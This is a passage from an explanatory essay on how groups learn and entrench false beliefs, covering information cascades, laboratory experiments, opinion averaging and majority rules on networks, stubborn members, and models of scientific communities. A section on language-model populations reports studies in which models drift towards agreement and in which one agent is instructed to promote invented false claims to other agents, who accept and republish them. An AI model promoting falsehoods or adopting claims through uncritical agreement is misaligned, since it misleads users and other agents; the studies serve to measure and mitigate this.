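In the example, no report has a likelihood ratio above 1.5, so no single report can outweigh a crowd whose choices have a ratio of 1.71. Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that a group may settle permanently on the wrong answer if there is any upper limit on how strong a private signal can be, but that it eventually settles on the right one if arbitrarily strong signals are possible in either direction.

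The reason is that however strongly earlier choices favor one option, some possible evidence is strong enough to outweigh them. Sooner or later, someone will receive such evidence and go against the crowd. Later people know that only very strong evidence could have led to that choice, so they take the dissent seriously. Each choice to conform also gives a little information, because the person could have received such evidence and evidently did not.

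Overwhelming signals could correct a group's error, but people lack them where evidence is scarce. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish a world in which such signals are extremely rare from one in which they don't exist. Learning may also be so slow that an observer could not tell it from no learning at all. And if obtaining a signal takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop doing it, because they can follow the crowd's opinion without either.

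Giving people finer choices can also help. Ann could only take the remedy or refuse it, which hid how confident she was. If she could show this, for instance by how much of the remedy she bought, later people could learn more from her choice. With enough options, the group gets arbitrarily close to the truth, but weak evidence requires very fine distinctions. In a version where signals are 51% accurate, increasing the number of options from 3 to 49 brings no improvement. Someone with a credence of 0.51 still picks the middle option, 0.5, because the next one up is 0.52. Everybody therefore picks the middle option whatever they have heard, so nobody can learn from anyone else's choice.

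If people told each other everything they had heard, the group would learn the truth. But people tend to give only one or two reasons for a choice. Even when each person tells the next one what their own signal was, wrong cascades can still form and last. Seeing how earlier choices turned out is not always enough either, because noisy results can favour the wrong option for long enough to start a cascade.

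### Cascades in the laboratory

In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), an experimenter drew balls from one of two urns, and participants had to say which urn it was. Each privately saw one draw, then announced a prediction in turn, and earned money if it was right. A cascade formed in most of the rounds where the early predictions made it rational to follow them.

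Later work showed that people copy less readily than the theory assumes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments. When participants would have done best to follow others against their own signal, most stuck with their signal. In these situations, participants earned only 53% of what they could have. The average participant contradicted their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. The odds against Carol's report were 1.14 to 1, so the average participant in her place would have trusted it and refused the remedy.

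The size of this bias is somewhat uncertain. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel enlarged Weizsäcker's data, changed the method and found a weaker tendency in the same direction. Whatever its size, the bias helps those who come later, because people who act on their own signals reveal them, even when doing so costs them money. Real cascades should therefore start later than the model predicts and be right somewhat more often.

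In all these experiments, people chose one at a time, after seeing everyone's earlier choices. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, showed that the results depend heavily on this arrangement. Each participant received a private whole number, positive or negative, and tried to state the sum of all the numbers received so far, including their own. They could see earlier participants' answers but not those participants' numbers, and they earned more for closer answers.

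When people moved one at a time, the task was easy. The previous entry should already include all the earlier numbers, so each person only had to add their own. Three-quarters did this, and most of the others counted earlier numbers more than once. Participants still earned more than they would have by ignoring everyone else (76% of the maximum, compared with 71%).

In the other version, four people moved at once in each round, which made the total easy to get wrong. Suppose the four numbers in the first round add up to 5 and those in the second to −2. Each second-round player correctly enters 5 plus their own number, so their four entries add up to 18. A third-round player who takes 18 as the total so far has counted the first-round numbers four times. To get the correct total of 3, the player must subtract three times the first-round total from 18.

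Few people managed this. Eyster and colleagues estimate that a little over a third of third-round players subtracted anything, and about a tenth of players in later rounds. In most games the final entries were ten times too extreme. Participants would have earned substantially more if they had ignored their predecessors, and the researchers believe theirs was the first experiment in which the chance to learn from others harmed people on average.

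Participants in Weizsäcker's data followed others too little, while those in the four-at-a-time game followed others far too much. Both could happen if people give others' choices a rough weight that takes little account of how much independent evidence those choices reflect. That weight will be too low when the choices are informative and too high when they mostly repeat one another. The number game may exaggerate or understate the problem outside the laboratory, as its designers accept. Its participants at least knew exactly who had seen what, which people reading restaurant reviews or asking friends for advice seldom know.

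### Groups that meet again and again

Ann and Bob each choose once and then leave, but colleagues, neighbours and members of a congregation see one another's choices for years and keep getting new evidence. One might expect such groups to correct any early mistake quickly, and large groups to do so fastest.

Harel, Mossel and colleagues proved otherwise in *Rational Groupthink* (2021). In their model, every member of a group reasons perfectly. In each round, each member receives a new private signal, chooses an action and then sees what all the others chose. Each member's own signals would eventually reveal the truth, so the chance of error shrinks towards zero, and the important question is how fast.

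If members share their signals, a group of a hundred learns a hundred times as fast as one person alone. If they see only one another's actions, there is a ceiling. For normal signals, which are like measurements with bell-shaped errors, the paper's result simplifies to this:

fastest possible learning, compared with one person alone = 4n ÷ (√n + 1)²

Here n is the number of people in the group. By the formula, a group of 4 learns at most 1.8 times as fast as one person, a group of 100 at most 3.3 times as fast, and a group of 10,000 at most 3.9 times as fast. The limit never reaches 4, so in the long run any number of people who see only one another's actions learn more slowly than four people who share their evidence.

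A wrong consensus can form by chance in the first few rounds. Members keep receiving new signals, most of which favour the truth. But a member who considers dissenting will reason that if the consensus were wrong, someone else would have noticed and dissented by now. Each further round of agreement therefore counts as more evidence for the consensus, so members need ever stronger private evidence to dissent.

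A larger group has more potential dissenters, but each of them also sees more people agreeing and so needs stronger evidence to dissent. These two effects nearly cancel, so extra members add little. For a given amount of agreement, though, there is a limit to how strong the evidence for dissenting must be. If dissent required extremely strong evidence, everyone would expect even people with serious doubts to stay silent, so silence would be less convincing.

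When a wrong consensus has lasted a long time, every member's private evidence, taken alone, almost certainly points strongly to the truth. They all keep choosing wrongly because each thinks the others must know better. Harel and colleagues call this rational groupthink, since nobody in the model wants to conform for its own sake.

They also examined the early rounds when evidence is spread thinly. They let the group grow while weakening each member's signals, so that the group as a whole received the same amount of evidence in every round. In a large enough group, everyone almost certainly repeats the first round's majority choice for the next several rounds. That majority is right at most 84% of the time. If members had pooled their signals, they would have been right about 98% of the time after four rounds.

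Rational groupthink eventually ends, because someone's evidence becomes strong enough to break the wrong consensus. The model therefore explains why a group might take a very long time to correct a mistake, but it does not show that the group never will. It also makes the demanding assumption that everyone sees everyone else's actions and can work out what perfectly rational colleagues would infer from them.

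Agranov and colleagues ran a very similar game with 606 students. A virtual urn held ten balls, six of them the same colour, and participants had twenty rounds to work out which colour was in the majority. In each round they guessed and then saw one new ball of their own, which had a 60% chance of being the majority colour. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned $20 and a wrong one $5. Some people saw only their own balls. Others, mostly in groups of eight, also saw the other members' guesses, balls, or both.

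Seeing other people's guesses raised the share of correct guesses by about 5 percentage points in the first half of the game and nearly 10 in the second. By round 13, participants who saw others' guesses were doing better than isolated participants did in round 20. As the theory predicts, they did not do as well as participants who saw others' balls.

When people saw only guesses, groups of eight were not detectably more accurate than groups of four. When people saw both balls and guesses, the larger groups were about 10 points more accurate. The lack of improvement with guesses alone resembles the ceiling in *Rational Groupthink*, but only loosely, because the theorem concerns the very long run. After twenty rounds, perfect reasoners who saw only guesses would still have done slightly better in the larger groups, with 90% of them right compared with 86% in the smaller ones.

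The experiment's main finding is more favourable to copying. Participants who could see every ball did about 5 points better if they could also see other participants' guesses, even though the guesses added no information. When the two colours were close, participants picked the leading colour 73% of the time if they saw only the balls and 79% if they also saw the guesses. When one colour was far ahead, they paid little attention to the guesses. Because people are bad at tallying dozens of balls, copying lets them correct one another's mistakes, a benefit that models of perfect reasoners leave out.

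Copying helped here but did a lot of harm in the number game, even though people moved several at a time in both. A likely reason is that a running total can become more extreme as it passes from one person to another, unlike a guess of red or green.

### Copying how little others look

People usually have to look for evidence, whereas in every model so far they receive it without looking. How hard they look may depend on how hard they see others looking. Sulik, Efferson and McKay (2021), in *Collectively jumping to conclusions*, tested this on 2,000 people in the United States.

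Each participant had to guess the majority colour in an urn of 100 beads, 60 of one colour and 40 of the other. They had an allowance of fifteen cents and could pay one cent for each bead they wanted to see. A correct guess earned 92 cents. The researchers arranged the participants in 100 chains of 20. In half of the chains, people could see how many beads each of their predecessors had paid for. They could not see the colours of those beads or what anyone had guessed, so they could copy how much evidence their predecessors had bought but not what they believed.

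Those who saw their predecessors' effort bought about 0.7 fewer beads, against an overall average of 6.6. The odds that they guessed correctly were about a quarter lower, and they earned about four cents less. Most of the difference came from more people buying no beads at all and fewer buying all fifteen. Some of those who bought nothing commented that a 60–40 split was close to a coin toss, so the beads weren't worth paying for, which is wrong but an easy mistake when evidence is weak.

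The effect is modest, and it was about as strong in people in the twentieth position as in the second, so there is no sign here of a group sliding towards total indifference to evidence. Still, in ten of the fifty chains where people saw their predecessors' effort, 60% of participants or fewer guessed correctly, compared with two of the fifty where they did not. Only one chain ended up wrong more often than right.

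The effect is small, but it matters because new evidence is what breaks cascades. Sulik and colleagues describe later laboratory work in which wrong cascades were unstable, and groups tended to move towards the truth if even a few people gathered a little information of their own. Their own experiment suggests that a group may not always have people who do this.

### Whether cascades last

In theory, cascades are fragile. The choices of the thousand people who took the remedy had a likelihood ratio of only 1.71. If one unfavourable report becomes public, and it is only as reliable as the report each of them heard in private, the odds in the remedy's favour fall to 1.14 to 1. The next person who has also heard something unfavourable will refuse the remedy despite the thousand people who took it, and the cascade will end.

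Even the possibility that the better option has changed can end a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which there is a 5% chance of such a change after a hundred people have chosen. The next person then follows their own signal instead of the crowd. The chance that the group ends up switching is over 9%, nearly twice the chance that the better option has changed.

Cascades explain fashions better than they explain beliefs that survive for generations. The survey's examples include surgical procedures that doctors adopted because their colleagues had, and later dropped, and songs whose popularity varied widely between separate online markets run by researchers. Belief in sorcery or rainmaking is more stable. If cascades contribute to such beliefs, something else must also sustain the beliefs.

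An error may persist because no new public evidence appears. Patients waiting for a transplant sometimes refuse a good kidney because the patients ahead of them in the queue refused it. If everyone refuses, nobody finds out that the kidney would have worked. Fear of disapproval can also keep people following the crowd after its choices no longer persuade them. Researchers have difficulty separating these causes in the field because they can see what people chose but seldom what they privately knew, so they cannot easily tell who ignored their own evidence.

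Fragility also depends on people realising how little a crowd knows. The person who refused the remedy after one bad report understood that a thousand choices contained hardly more evidence than Ann's. Judging by the number game, most people would not realise this. Someone who treated just ten of those choices as independent signals would put the odds that the remedy works at 58 to 1. One bad report would lower the odds to 38 to 1, and it would take ten bad reports in total to bring them back to even.

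## How repeated conversation counts the same evidence many times

In an information cascade, each person chooses once, but friends and colleagues discuss the same question repeatedly. What one of them says in March may partly repeat what another said in February. Someone who heard both and treats the March opinion as entirely new counts some of the same evidence twice.

Suppose two friends have each heard one favourable report about the remedy, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. When they compare notes, each multiplies the two ratios and reaches odds of 2.25 to 1, or a credence of 0.69, which is all their evidence can justify. If they talk again the next week, and each treats the other's new confidence as independent of their own, the odds rise to 5 to 1. The odds reach 26 to 1 in a third such conversation and 657 to 1 in a fourth, so both friends become practically certain on the basis of two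 weak reports.

Most models of conversation use one of two rules that avoid this runaway growth in confidence. Under the first, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, people repeatedly average their own credence with their neighbours'. Under the second, people hear only which side their neighbours take, and they adopt the majority view. Both rules still count the same evidence more than once, and either can leave a group with a false belief.

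### Averaging your neighbours' opinions

Averaging opinions is reasonable in a first conversation, when everyone's opinion rests on separate evidence, but it is a mistake to keep averaging once those opinions already reflect one another.

Suppose the remedy works, and Helen has four friends who talk to her but not to one another, forming a star network with Helen at its hub. Each friend has heard a favourable report and has a credence of 0.6 that the remedy works. Helen has heard a stronger but misleading report, and her credence is 0.2. If they shared their reports, all five would reach a credence of 0.56. Instead, they share only their credences, and in each round everyone averages their own credence with those they hear, weighting each equally. Helen therefore averages five numbers, and each friend averages two.

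| Round | Helen's credence | Each friend's credence | Weight of Helen's first opinion in her current credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 37% |
| Eventually | 0.45 | 0.45 | 38% |

After one round, Helen has given her friends' evidence its proper weight and leans towards the truth. But her friends have moved halfway towards her original opinion. In the second round she hears that opinion back from four people and counts it again. The group settles on a probability of 0.45, which leans slightly away from the truth.

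With equal weights and two-way links, a simple formula gives each person's share of influence over the final opinion:

influence = (number of neighbours + 1) ÷ (the sum of this number over everyone in the group)

Helen's number is 5 and each friend's is 2, so the total is 13. Helen therefore has 5/13 of the influence, or 38%, and each friend has 2/13, or 15%. A fair share would be 20%. Helen's opinion counts for more because it reaches everyone and comes back to her from everyone, not because anyone decided to trust her more.

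### When averaging works in a large group

Adding more friends to a star does little to dilute Helen's mistake. With a thousand friends instead of four, she would still have 1,001/3,001 of the influence, or about a third. In a ring of a thousand people, where everyone has two neighbours, each person would have a thousandth. People in a ring also hear their own opinions back, but everyone's opinion is double counted equally, so this doesn't distort the result.

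Golub and Jackson (2010) turned this contrast into a general condition. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) summarises it as saying that people who average can reach precise estimates in large networks if and only if nobody's position is too prominent. More exactly, the most influential person's share of influence must shrink towards zero as the group grows. Like Condorcet's jury theorem, the result assumes independent judgments. It also assumes that people's first estimates are right on average.

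Even when the condition holds, averaging credences wastes most of the evidence. Suppose a thousand people in a ring each hear one report that is right 60% of the time. About 600 start with a credence of 0.6 in the truth and 400 with 0.4, so averaging eventually brings everyone to about 0.52. If they had shared the reports instead, they would have become almost certain of the truth. The group still favors the truth, but so slightly that a little misleading news could change its mind.

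### Following the majority

People often know which side others are on but not how sure they are. A simple rule in that case is for each person to adopt the majority view among themselves and their neighbours, and to keep their current view if there is a tie.

Suppose there are two groups of five people. Everyone talks to everyone else in their own group, and a single link joins one member of the first group to one member of the second. Everyone in the first group believes that the remedy is useless, and everyone in the second believes, correctly, that it works. Four members of the first group hear only people who agree with them. The fifth, who has the outside link, hears four people who agree and one who disagrees, so the majority is five to one, counting their own view. Nobody changes their mind, so the count is the same in every later round and the first group stays wrong for ever.

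This is the simplest model of people sustaining one another's belief. Each member believes because the other four do, and none of them needs to be stubborn, afraid or badly informed about what the others think. More contact with outsiders may not help. If the linked member got to know everyone in the other group, the count would be five against five, and under the rule that member would still keep the old view.

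If each of the group's five members starts with one report that is right 60% of the time, there is a 32% chance that at least three of them start out wrong. Within two rounds the others join them, even if the group was initially split three to two. No one has received new evidence, but the members who switched now count as further support for the view they adopted. Of a thousand groups like this, each with one link to another group, about 317 would stay wrong permanently.

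Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, call a group a clan if each member has at least as many links inside it as outside. They prove that if everyone in a clan follows the majority rule and the clan ever agrees, it never changes its mind. Large networks therefore fail to learn if the share of people in small clans doesn't shrink toward zero as the network grows. They also show that such clans are common in networks where people have few links and their friends tend to know each other, which is often true of real networks. They simulated the majority rule on maps of who talks to whom in 75 Indian villages, using signals that were 60% accurate. On average, 20–25% of people got stuck on the wrong answer, and in the worst village over 45% did.

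The trap depends on people not revealing exactly how confident they are. If the two groups of five averaged exact credences instead, the linked member would shift slightly towards the outsiders, the other four would shift slightly towards that member, and the groups would eventually agree. Five people on their own would agree after one round, but the gap between the two groups would take about a dozen rounds to halve. The economics overview *Networks* (2016) makes the same point about homophily, which can let opinions converge quickly within groups but only slowly between them. Chandrasekhar and colleagues found that people can still get stuck if they can express several degrees of confidence but not the small differences in between.

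A group may keep an inferior opinion even when its members know of a better one. Goldstone, Dubova and colleagues (2023), in *The Spread of Beliefs in Partially Modularized Communities*, simulated 200 people in four communities who chose among ten opinions, some more useful than others. On average, people had about six neighbours in their own community and fewer than one outside it, and they gave outsiders' opinions a tenth of the weight they gave insiders'. They could see exactly how useful each neighbour's opinion was. Some communities still kept an inferior opinion, because many fellow believers together carried more weight than a few outsiders with a better one.

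In the same simulations, however, people who added up their neighbours' support for each opinion generally ended up with better opinions than people who considered only each opinion's average usefulness. Individual choices were partly random, so an opinion that many neighbours had chosen was more likely to be a good one, and people who ignored popularity to avoid the trap would have lost this information.

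### Members who never change their minds

When people update by averaging their credences, one person who never updates can eventually bring everyone else to their view. Suppose five people all talk to one another. Four start with a credence of 0.9 in a true claim, and the fifth always says 0.1. Each round, the four move a fifth of the way from their current credence toward 0.1. They are at about 0.5 after three rounds and below 0.2 after ten, even though the stubborn member has only repeated the same opinion and given them no new reason to doubt the claim.

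A steady supply of evidence delays this outcome but may not prevent it. *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* (Vial and Subramanian, 2019) models a large network in which ordinary members receive a new noisy signal every round and a few stubborn members promote a falsehood. The ordinary members first learn the truth and later "forget" it. Very roughly, if one in a thousand of the voices people hear is stubborn, the ordinary members still believe the truth after far fewer than a thousand rounds of discussion, but no longer do after far more than a thousand. The model favours the stubborn members, because their professed confidence grows as fast as if they received new evidence for the falsehood every round.

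Under the majority rule, one stubborn person has much less influence. A permanent dissenter in the mistaken group of five would leave each of the others facing a majority of at least four to two, so they would keep their false belief. A lone dissenter who is right can therefore do more to correct a group whose members average opinions, because they shift slightly each time they hear the dissenter, whereas members who follow the majority don't shift at all until enough people dissent to form one.

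### How people reason in experiments

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people, like most players of the number game, fail to allow for overlap between their sources. But the two rules above are more specific than a general tendency to overcount, and the evidence for them is mixed.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested the majority rule on 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City. They placed participants in networks of seven and showed everyone a map of their network. There were two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, and the other with two yellow and five blue. Each participant privately saw one ball and guessed which bag it came from. Participants then saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average. In India, participants could earn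 somewhat less than a day's wage for a correct guess.

The researchers examined clans that had agreed on the wrong bag when perfect reasoners would have corrected themselves. In India, 95% of these clans stayed wrong. In Mexico, 30% did, though there were only 33 such cases. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the Indian villagers and 50% of the Mexican students reasoned like perfect Bayesians, while the rest followed the majority. Both estimates are imprecise, and the two samples differed in too many ways to show that education made the difference. Still, the Indian result is close to what the two groups of five would suggest.

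Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, conclude that people discount neighbours whose information overlaps, but more crudely than a perfect reasoner would. Their experiments also used groups of seven, in which exactly four people received correct signals, and varied how much participants knew about the network. This knowledge affected how many guesses were correct, although it would be useless to someone who simply counted neighbours' guesses. Simple counting matched more individual choices than perfect reasoning did, but each model correctly predicted only about 25–30% of the opinions on which groups agreed.

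The models fit larger groups no better. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026), groups of 18 played a similar game with signals that were 70% accurate. After seeing their neighbours' first guesses, people whose own guess was in the local minority kept it too often. Later, people copied better-informed neighbours less than they should have. Neither rule predicts these habits, which resemble the reluctance to follow others in the cascade experiments.

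This reluctance was especially harmful in networks where one person was connected to everyone. That person could see all the first guesses and should have been the best informed. But central people tended to keep their own first guesses, and the others, perhaps sensing this, did not trust them enough. These groups often failed even when a large majority had received correct signals.

The researchers then gave the central person no signal and told everyone so. In one of the networks, this eliminated over 70% of the mistakes that central people had made when their own signal put them in the minority, and the others copied the central person more. Helen's group would likewise have done better if she had passed on her friends' views without adding her own.

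### Better individuals in a worse group

When people estimate a number, such as how many sweets are in a jar, their behaviour is closer to averaging, and talking helps more often. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people for estimates, showed them their peers' estimates and let them revise. In networks where the same number of people saw each person's estimates, the group's average usually became more accurate. In networks with one highly central person, the average was more likely to get worse, as the star example suggests. Simple averaging with equal influence would have left the group's average unchanged, but in the equal networks it improved because more accurate people tended to revise less, which gave them more influence over the others.

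Friedkin and Bullo (2017) studied small groups discussing problems that had a correct answer. A model in which people average one another's opinions but stay partly attached to their own first opinions helped explain when a group settled on the truth and when it abandoned it.

A group's average can get worse while most of its members get better. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, start from an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

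average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates

Error here means squared distance from the truth, and spread means the variance of the guesses. Suppose the true number is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110, which has an error of 100. Their individual errors average 967, and the spread accounts for the difference of 867. If they then talk and all settle on 120, the error of the group's average quadruples to 400, but the average individual error falls from 967 to 400. The person who guessed 150 is now much closer to the truth, while the person who was exactly right is now off by 20.

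Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, including the one by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. Estimates moved closer together in 90% of the trials. When the group's average improved, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse. In open discussion and in networks where everyone had equal influence, this was also true when the group's average got worse. In highly centralised networks, people's odds of improving in that case were not reliably different from chance. The people who were usually the most accurate also benefited.

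Talking helped individuals mainly by reducing the differences between their estimates, so it would help much less in a congregation or laboratory whose members already share a false belief. The trials also tested strangers estimating numbers once or a few times, not friends who had shared convictions for years.

### Populations of language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, increasingly work in groups and read one another's messages. Researchers can also measure how opinions change far more precisely in these models than in people. Two studies from October 2026 found that such groups can come to share false beliefs whatever the shape of their network.

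*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested eight small, openly available models, measuring each model's credence from the probabilities it assigned to possible numerical answers. In each of 73,080 controlled exchanges, a model that had apparently already stated a credence read a peer's opinion and answered again. The claims included well-known myths, such as goldfish having a three-second memory. Dhayalkar also ran groups of twelve models for eight rounds in star, ring, complete and small-world networks, and used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000.

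For four of the eight models, populations came to believe false claims in most simulations, in every kind of network tested. In the real groups of twelve, the final average credence in false claims was 0.79 for one model from Google's Gemma family and 0.14 for a Llama model from Meta. A model's final credence varied by at most 0.11 across networks, compared with differences of up to 0.82 between models. Larger models were not always more accurate, since a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters ended up believing the false claims and the 3-billion-parameter version did not.

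These results differ from the classical averaging rules in three ways. First, an average always lies between the numbers that go into it, but the models' new credences fell outside that range in 22% to 68% of exchanges, and some moved away from the peer's opinion. Second, when two people who give each other equal weight swap opinions, their average stays the same under the classical rules, but the models' average drifted. Third, the classical rules give a neighbour the same weight however the message is worded, but the wording mattered for most of these models.

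Drift has the largest consequences. If each round raises the average credence by 0.02, a population that starts at 0.3 will reach 0.9 after thirty rounds, and one that starts at 0.7 will get there in ten. Under averaging, the network determines whose starting opinion counts most, but it no longer affects the result once drift has wiped out the starting opinions. The two smallest models drifted upwards about as much on false claims as on true ones, so their drift was a general tendency to agree.

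The study's title somewhat overstates the result, because under classical averaging, too, better connections mainly speed up agreement, and they don't change the final average when influence is equal. The more telling result is that for three of the eight models, the starting opinions made almost no difference to where the simulated populations ended up. Drift can't fully explain why the two larger models came to believe false claims, because their average drift on such claims was slightly downwards in the controlled exchanges. All the group results on false claims come from two claims, and Dhayalkar accepts that much larger models may behave differently.

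In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including the much larger GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. They invented 540 false claims about things that don't exist. In each main trial, they instructed one agent to promote a claim to five others, which had no instructions. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and could search a simulated web. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article on that web supporting it.

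Asked on their own, the models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds in a group, acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and the network. For most models, the network affected how quickly agents settled on the claim more than how many accepted it. One likely reason is that all the agents searched the same web, which linked them regardless of who messaged whom. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with 47% acceptance when every agent heard from every other and 34% when the agents formed two communities.

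When an agent that believes the promoter writes an article, the next agent finds what looks like a second source and can count the same evidence twice. But acceptance stayed high even when the researchers stopped persuaded agents from publishing, so messages, memories and the promoter's own articles were enough to sustain the belief. When Yu and colleagues removed the promoter halfway through trials with two of the smaller models, average acceptance changed by less than one percentage point. Adding articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance from 84% to 57%, and sending a correction directly to every agent reduced it to 28%.

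## How a community can stop testing the alternative

In most of the models so far, people received evidence whatever they believed, but in practice people often have to try something to learn about it. A gardener who thinks tomato worms are deadly never picks one up, and a doctor who thinks a treatment is inferior doesn't prescribe it. If everyone in a community reaches the same conclusion, they stop producing the evidence that might change their minds.

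The economists Bala and Goyal published a model of this kind of learning in 1998. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) applied it to scientists, and many later models of scientific communities build on it.

### The trap

Suppose doctors choose between two treatments. They know treatment A cures half of patients. Treatment B is new, and they know only that it cures either slightly more than half or slightly less. In fact it cures slightly more. In each round, every doctor treats a fixed number of patients, using B if the doctor's credence that B is better is at least 0.5, and A otherwise. Doctors then see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and update their credences by Bayes' theorem.

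The doctors learn nothing from using A, because they already know how often it works. Their credences therefore change only while somebody is using B. Eventually, either everyone becomes practically certain that B is better, or everyone's credence falls below 0.5. Once everyone is below 0.5, they never use B again and so cannot discover their mistake.

A doctor working alone can easily give up on B even when it is the better treatment. Suppose B cures 60% of patients, and the doctor thinks it cures either 60% or 40%. Each cure then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in B's favour, and each failure cancels one cure. A doctor who starts with a credence of 0.6 in the higher rate and treats one patient at a time will give up on B as soon as failures outnumber cures by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)², or 44%. A doctor who kept using B regardless would eventually learn that it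 was better.

A doctor is more likely to give up on the better treatment when the treatments are harder to tell apart. If B cures 51% of patients and the doctor thinks the rate is either 51% or 49%, failures must outnumber cures by eleven before the doctor gives up on B. There is a 64% chance that this will happen at some point, because cures are only slightly more common than failures.

Neighbours offer some protection. A lone doctor who starts with a credence below 0.5 never tries B. If starting credences are random and B is only slightly better, a lone doctor settles on B only about 31% of the time. Doctors with neighbours can reject B and later return to it, because they still see results from anyone who uses it. The group settles on the worse treatment only if everyone rejects B at the same time, and simulated groups usually settle on B.

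### When fewer connections help

Zollman simulated groups of three to ten people in rings, complete networks and wheels (rings with one extra person linked to everyone). He also tried every possible network of six people. Groups with more connections agreed sooner but were more often wrong, a result that other researchers call the Zollman effect.

Suppose six doctors all start with a credence of 0.6 in B and treat ten patients each with it. B does cure 60% of patients, but in the first round five of the doctors cure five patients each and the sixth cures only three. In a complete network, everyone sees all 60 results, which include four more failures than cures. Everyone's credence falls to 0.23, so nobody uses B again.

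In a ring, only the unlucky doctor and that doctor's two neighbours see the bad batch, and these three give up on B. The other three have seen equal numbers of cures and failures, so they stay at 0.6 and keep using B. If their next results are typical, the unlucky doctor's neighbours will be back at 0.6 after two more rounds. The ring provides this protection but slows learning, since each doctor sees the results of only three doctors instead of six.

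In *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2019) suggest that something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. In the early 1900s, some scientists thought that bacteria caused ulcers and others blamed stomach acid, and there was evidence for both theories. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer took stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. A generation of researchers turned away from the bacterial theory and worked on treatments for acid.

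About thirty years later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial theory. When other scientists remained sceptical, Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The ulcer case is a better example of the trap than of the Zollman effect. Stomachs do contain bacteria, so Palmer's failure to find any in a thousand stomachs suggests a faulty method rather than the kind of bad luck that misleads doctors in the model. Repeating the search on more patients would probably have given the same wrong answer. If some researchers had never heard of Palmer's study, they might have kept looking for bacteria, but nobody can check this. O'Connor and Weatherall say only that the effect "arguably" played a part.

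The effect also appears only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, A worked 50% of the time and B 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested success rates for B of up to 70%, groups of 4 to 100 people, and 1 to 6,000 trials per person in each round, with at least 10,000 runs of each combination. Rings were noticeably more reliable than complete networks only when groups were small, people collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. In other conditions, having fewer connections only slowed learning.

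The example of the six doctors shows why more data removes the problem. In a complete network, the chance that the first round turns all of them against B falls from about 4% if they treat ten patients each to less than one in a million if they treat a hundred each. In an earlier version of their paper, Rosenstock and colleagues (2016) called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities.

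However, the Zollman effect appears in conditions much like those in which false beliefs last longest, because evidence is scarce in both. These conditions also make the error less harmful. When B works 50.1% of the time, doctors who wrongly stay with A cure one fewer patient in every thousand. The effect therefore can't explain why a community keeps a belief that does it obvious harm.

### Distrusting people who disagree

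In the basic model, everyone takes everyone else's results at face value. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, examined what happens when people put less trust in results from someone who disagrees with them. Their rule simplifies to this:

change in credence = change under full trust × (1 − m × difference between the two people's credences)

The number m sets how quickly trust falls as disagreement grows. If the bracket is zero or less, the person ignores the evidence. With m = 2, people ignore evidence from anyone whose credence differs from theirs by 0.5 or more.

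Suppose that m = 2, an enthusiast has a credence of 0.6 in B, and a sceptic has a credence of 0.3. The enthusiast tries B on ten patients, cures seven, and rises to 0.88. If the sceptic fully trusted these results, they would rise to 0.68 and start using B. But because their credences differed by 0.3, the sceptic makes only 40% of that change and ends up at 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown to 0.43, so the sceptic will give the enthusiast's next results only 14% of their full weight.

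A sceptic who started at 0.2 would rise only to 0.27. The gap between them would then be 0.61, and the sceptic would ignore the enthusiast's later results unless the enthusiast lost confidence. In a larger group, this can produce two stable camps, one almost certain that B is better and the other unwilling to try it.

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated only complete networks, so both camps received the same data. Over all the settings they tried, 50% of groups split permanently, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the falsehood. These percentages depend on the settings chosen, so O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking them too seriously. They count a group as split even if only one member holds out. More generally, more people ended up wrong when trust fell more quickly with disagreement.

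In a harsher version of the model, people treat results from someone they strongly disagree with as a reason to believe the opposite. When these groups split, the sceptics' credences fell below 0.01, and more people usually ended up wrong than when sceptics ignored the other side.

Permanent camps form only if people completely ignore those whose beliefs differ enough from their own. If everyone always keeps a little influence over everyone else, the group eventually agrees, but distrust still delays agreement. *Ignorance in Social Networks* measured this delay in simulations where permanent splits were impossible. The table shows the average number of rounds that complete networks of 16 people took to agree on the truth when B was better by 0.1 percentage points, excluding groups that agreed on the wrong option.

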